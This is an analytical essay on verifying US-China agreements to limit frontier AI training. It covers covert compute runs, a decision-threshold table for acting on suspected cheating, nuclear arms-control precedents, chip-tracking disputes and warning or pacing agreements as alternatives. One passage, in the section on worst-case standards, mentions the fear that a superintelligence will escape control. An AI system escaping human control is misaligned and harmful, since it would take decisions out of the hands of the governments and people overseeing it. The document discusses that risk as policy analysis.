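Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the danger would grow during the deal as more companies and countries acquired enough chips and software for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. A project that secretly used all the banned methods might have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a week. Each side would be tempted to do this first for fear that someone else was about to. If Forethought is right about the speed, monthly inspections would be far too infrequent.

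Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting the advance towards superintelligence because they fear that building it too early could cause human extinction. They call verification a key part of their agreement because the parties do not trust one another. The agreement sets a ceiling of 10^24 operations, which 320 H100s could reach in 90 days. To rule out a hidden group of that size by counting alone, a state would have to account for about 99.98% of China's chips.

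The earlier calculation for deciding when to act on a suspicion shows how people come to ask for such high figures. A government should stay in the agreement only if the remaining chance of cheating is below F / (F + M), where M is the harm from a missed violation and F is the harm from acting on a false alarm. The table shows how good a check must be for a clean result to bring the chance below that threshold, assuming a 5% false alarm rate.

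| Cost of a missed violation compared with a false alarm | Highest acceptable chance of cheating | Detection needed if the chance was 2% before the check | Detection needed if the chance was 20% before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | No check needed | 58% |
| 99 times | 1% | 53% | 96% |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 95% | 99.6% |

The conventional 90% is enough in only half of these cases. So two people can agree on how well the instruments work and still disagree about whether they are good enough, if one trusts the rival less or fears a missed violation more.

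The case for near certainty is weaker if withdrawing over a false alarm would set off an unrestrained race to superintelligence, because the false alarm may then be nearly as disastrous as a missed violation. If so, F is close to M, and the government should not withdraw unless it thinks cheating is about as likely as not. People who fear such a race therefore have reason to fear the agreement's collapse as well as cheating. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of Plan A's authors, ranks a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project.

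The one-week estimate also concerns a world some years from now, with far more computing power and a large stock of forbidden methods. It is therefore a much stronger reason to demand better verification as an agreement ages than to reject a first agreement that falls short of that standard.

Some routes to a violation are also too large to hide. Plan A estimates that training a model on ordinary phones and computers, which nobody tracks, would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips. A verifying state can reasonably leave this route almost unwatched and spend its effort on hidden data centers.

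### Rivals who cheat and go unpunished

Another group of critics doubts that more certainty would help. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge (2026) argues that America's adversaries ignore treaties when they become inconvenient, while the United States obeys even their "spirit". In the foreword, Keith Payne, one of the institute's founders, writes that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance". On this account, officials come to value the negotiating process so much that they overlook violations to protect it.

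Several of Dodge's examples show rivals using the freedom a treaty left them, or declining to copy American restraint, rather than violating an agreement. The Soviet Union greatly increased its warheads after the 1972 SALT agreements, which limited launchers instead of warheads. China began a large nuclear buildup while the United States was barely modernizing its own forces, but China had not agreed to limit its arsenal. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it limited training runs and a rival put its effort into better methods.

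Other cases support Dodge better. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program that violated a treaty, and Russia appears to have built a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Payne also cites the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control "must fail" between hostile states and becomes possible only as their hostility fades. The INF Treaty fits that view fairly well, since it came as relations were improving, but SALT fits it less well, because the two sides were still bitter rivals and three American administrations judged Soviet compliance to be excellent.

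If Dodge and Payne are right about Washington, raising the standard of proof would not solve the problem. A government that does nothing when it is 95% sure may also do nothing at 99%. Deciding on its responses in advance would help more, because how likely detection must be to deter a rival depends on what the rival expects to lose if caught. Dodge suggests a standing "Red Team" to challenge wishful thinking about arms control. Such a team might have helped with the biological weapons program, but someone would also need to challenge the team's suspicions, because Washington long maintained a mistaken charge about the size of Soviet nuclear tests.

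### Against worst-case standards

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, warn against planning verification around the worst case. They explain that the more damage a technology could do, the harder governments find it to ignore the worst case. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. In AI, the corresponding fears are that a superintelligence will escape control and that an adversary will cross some crucial threshold first.

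Panda and McKeon also object that AI researchers mix up IAEA safeguards with arms control between rivals. A standard that suits one may not suit the other. The IAEA looks for enough material for a first bomb. A compute agreement between two states that already have powerful models seems more like arms control, unless the next model would be as decisive as a first bomb.

They think politics has held back nuclear verification more than technology has. They still want the technical work done now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and they propose an exchange between verification experts.

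Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* gives an example of scientists testing a frightening possibility instead of treating its severity as evidence that it would happen. In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found that it could not.

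That warning is fair, but severity does belong in a decision about verification. It raises M, the cost of a missed violation, and so lowers the chance of cheating that a government should tolerate. It should not also raise the government's estimate of how likely cheating is, because that would count the same danger twice. In the table, if fear raised the cost ratio from 99 to 999 and the prior from 2% to 20%, the required detection would rise from 53% to 99.6%.

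Daley argues that demanding more certainty can make it harder to get. An inspected state may withhold information because it fears spying. Legislators, officials and intelligence agencies in the verifying state, whose support the agreement needs, then use the remaining doubts to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which renews the fear of spying. Advances in AI speed up this cycle because they help analysts extract more secrets from the same data and engineers get more from a permitted training run.

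Daley uses the test-ban debate to show how doubt becomes a political tool. A country can weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, but nobody then knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed it would work very well and said any chance of evasion was unacceptable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity and hide the work. Daley expects similar arguments over compute limits, including "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

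The same negotiations suggest that the cycle is not inevitable, because Washington asked for fewer inspections as seismology improved. Moscow still rejected the lower number, which is closer to what Daley would predict.

Daley proposes that experts test claimed methods of evasion under conditions both sides have accepted in advance, with disclosed funding, independent replication and published margins of error. A panel with security clearances could assess the more sensitive methods and release only its conclusions. A government that wanted more access would then have to point to a tested weakness. Scientists took two decades to do something similar for nuclear testing, which is far too long for AI. The tests also would not settle how much risk to accept, and Daley expects them to slow the cycle but not end it.

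### Bargains that need less evidence

States could also ask for less certainty if they agreed to fewer restrictions. Daley discusses an agreement, meant to prevent surprises, in which both sides could keep training models of any size if each declared its large runs in advance and let the other monitor them.

Under such an agreement, a hidden training run would give the rival a head start, but a missed violation would do less harm because the verifying state would not have held back its own training. If a missed violation were 9 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 99 times, a state that initially saw a 20% chance of cheating would need a 58% chance of detecting it instead of 96%. The rival would also have less reason to cheat, because it could train the same model openly.

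The threshold still matters because smaller training runs need fewer chips and are harder to find. A warning agreement with a low threshold could therefore be harder to verify than a ban with a high one, though failure would matter less. A warning agreement also requires inspectors to find runs quickly. Daley says that discovering a run only after engineers have trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

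A limit on the pace of AI development would fall between a warning and a ban. Dario Amodei has suggested that the United States and China might eventually put a "speed limit" on AI progress, though he admits it would be very difficult, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Suppose an agreement let its compute ceiling triple every year, and a rival secretly trained a model with three times the compute allowed at the time. If methods improved sixfold a year, the complying state could match that model in less than five months, compared with more than seven under a fixed ceiling. The rising ceiling makes a breach less valuable, but it also allows more of the progress that the agreement was meant to slow.

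Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that an agreement on pacing would need only a narrow set of checkable claims, and that each side could keep its model weights and training data secret. This makes the evidence easier to obtain but doesn't change how much a government will want.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) favors an even more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel", which would make each country more aware of the other's safety practices. A government misled about those practices would lose something, but much less than one that had stopped its own training because it believed a false declaration.

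Even a modest promise can be hard to verify. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets with the intent of helping their companies. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls the promise unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Kimmel also recalls that the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defense secretary during the 2023 spy balloon crisis, although the two countries had a line for such emergencies. An AI alert channel could fail in the same way. A compute ceiling would restrict both states much more, but it would limit something they can count.

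Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate 12 possible topics for a US-China dialogue on AI safety. Those who had taken part in official talks gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. People involved in unofficial talks about AI safety were more optimistic about nearly every topic, perhaps because they knew the technology better and the official participants had experienced failed negotiations.

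Baker suggests starting with an incomplete verification system, as long as it has the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly if governments later want to. A warning agreement could be that starting point. Inspectors would learn how to count chips and settle false alarms while mistakes still had fairly minor consequences. The two governments could tighten the limits afterwards, though there is a risk that they never would.

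### Would Washington and Beijing choose the same threshold?

American officials have talked about verification mostly as a reason not to make an agreement. In September 2026 David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", the Associated Press reported. This is too sweeping, since inspectors with access could count the chips at a declared site today, but it is closer to the truth for hidden sites and for the details of what chips compute. Trump went further in Shenzhen, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Better verification might answer Sacks's objection, but it would not satisfy someone who opposes the limit itself.

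Beijing's public objections are mostly about fairness. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. An account linked to Chinese state media wrote in September that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked equally well on its own companies. That is also a demand for evidence, but about American domestic rules rather than a treaty.

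Some Chinese experts ask for strong proof. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong argues that outsiders should be able to check tamper-evident records of what a model did, using cryptography that reveals nothing about its weights or data. A government could accept this more easily than inspectors reading its code, but it would still have to accept foreign checkers, and China's current rules give even domestic ones a limited role. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express, that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no independent evaluator has a right to continuing access during development. The United States would probably not accept China's assurance that its own regulators had carried out an inspection.

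Chip tracking can give one state evidence of compliance while looking like a security threat to the other. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing's suspicion is hard to dispel. Harack and colleagues find that a state cannot rule out a hidden backdoor in an advanced chip unless it helps to verify the chip's design and manufacture. They think monitoring devices outside the chip have a much better chance of satisfying both sides.

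*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers for the Safe AI Forum, discusses how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each country can check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It describes three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. The abstract refers to "greater confidence" and "mutually acceptable arrangements" but doesn't set a level of confidence that both governments should reach. The governments may well find it easier to agree on what to check and how to test the tools than on a numerical threshold. Each could then apply its own standard to the same evidence.

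Washington's and Beijing's standards would probably differ because the United States has more chips. With 1% of its chips, the United States could complete its own run of 10^26 operations in about 20 days, while China would need nearly five months with the same share of its chips. By Nitze's test, the United States can therefore tolerate later detection of a violation. Beijing would also need more precise accounts, because the United States has far more chips among which to hide a stock. But American companies disclose a good deal about their data centers, which gives Beijing evidence that Washington may lack about China.

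A lead in models has a similar effect. If China is about seven months behind, a secret run that gained it two and a half months would still leave it behind. The same breach by the United States would widen the gap to more than nine months. The leader can therefore tolerate missing a somewhat larger violation, if its lead is real and methods do not suddenly improve. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead partly for this reason, to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations.

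But the leader also has less reason to sign. Daley notes that if a large lead could become permanent, a warning system would mainly help the state that was behind. China may not want to sign while it is behind either. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see proposals like Plan A as a covert way to contain it, and draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where China seems to prefer pursuing parity to negotiating limits while it has fewer weapons. If China waited until it had caught up in AI, the two governments might find equal limits easier to accept. But they would also need to detect smaller violations, because even a few months' advantage would then decide which was ahead.
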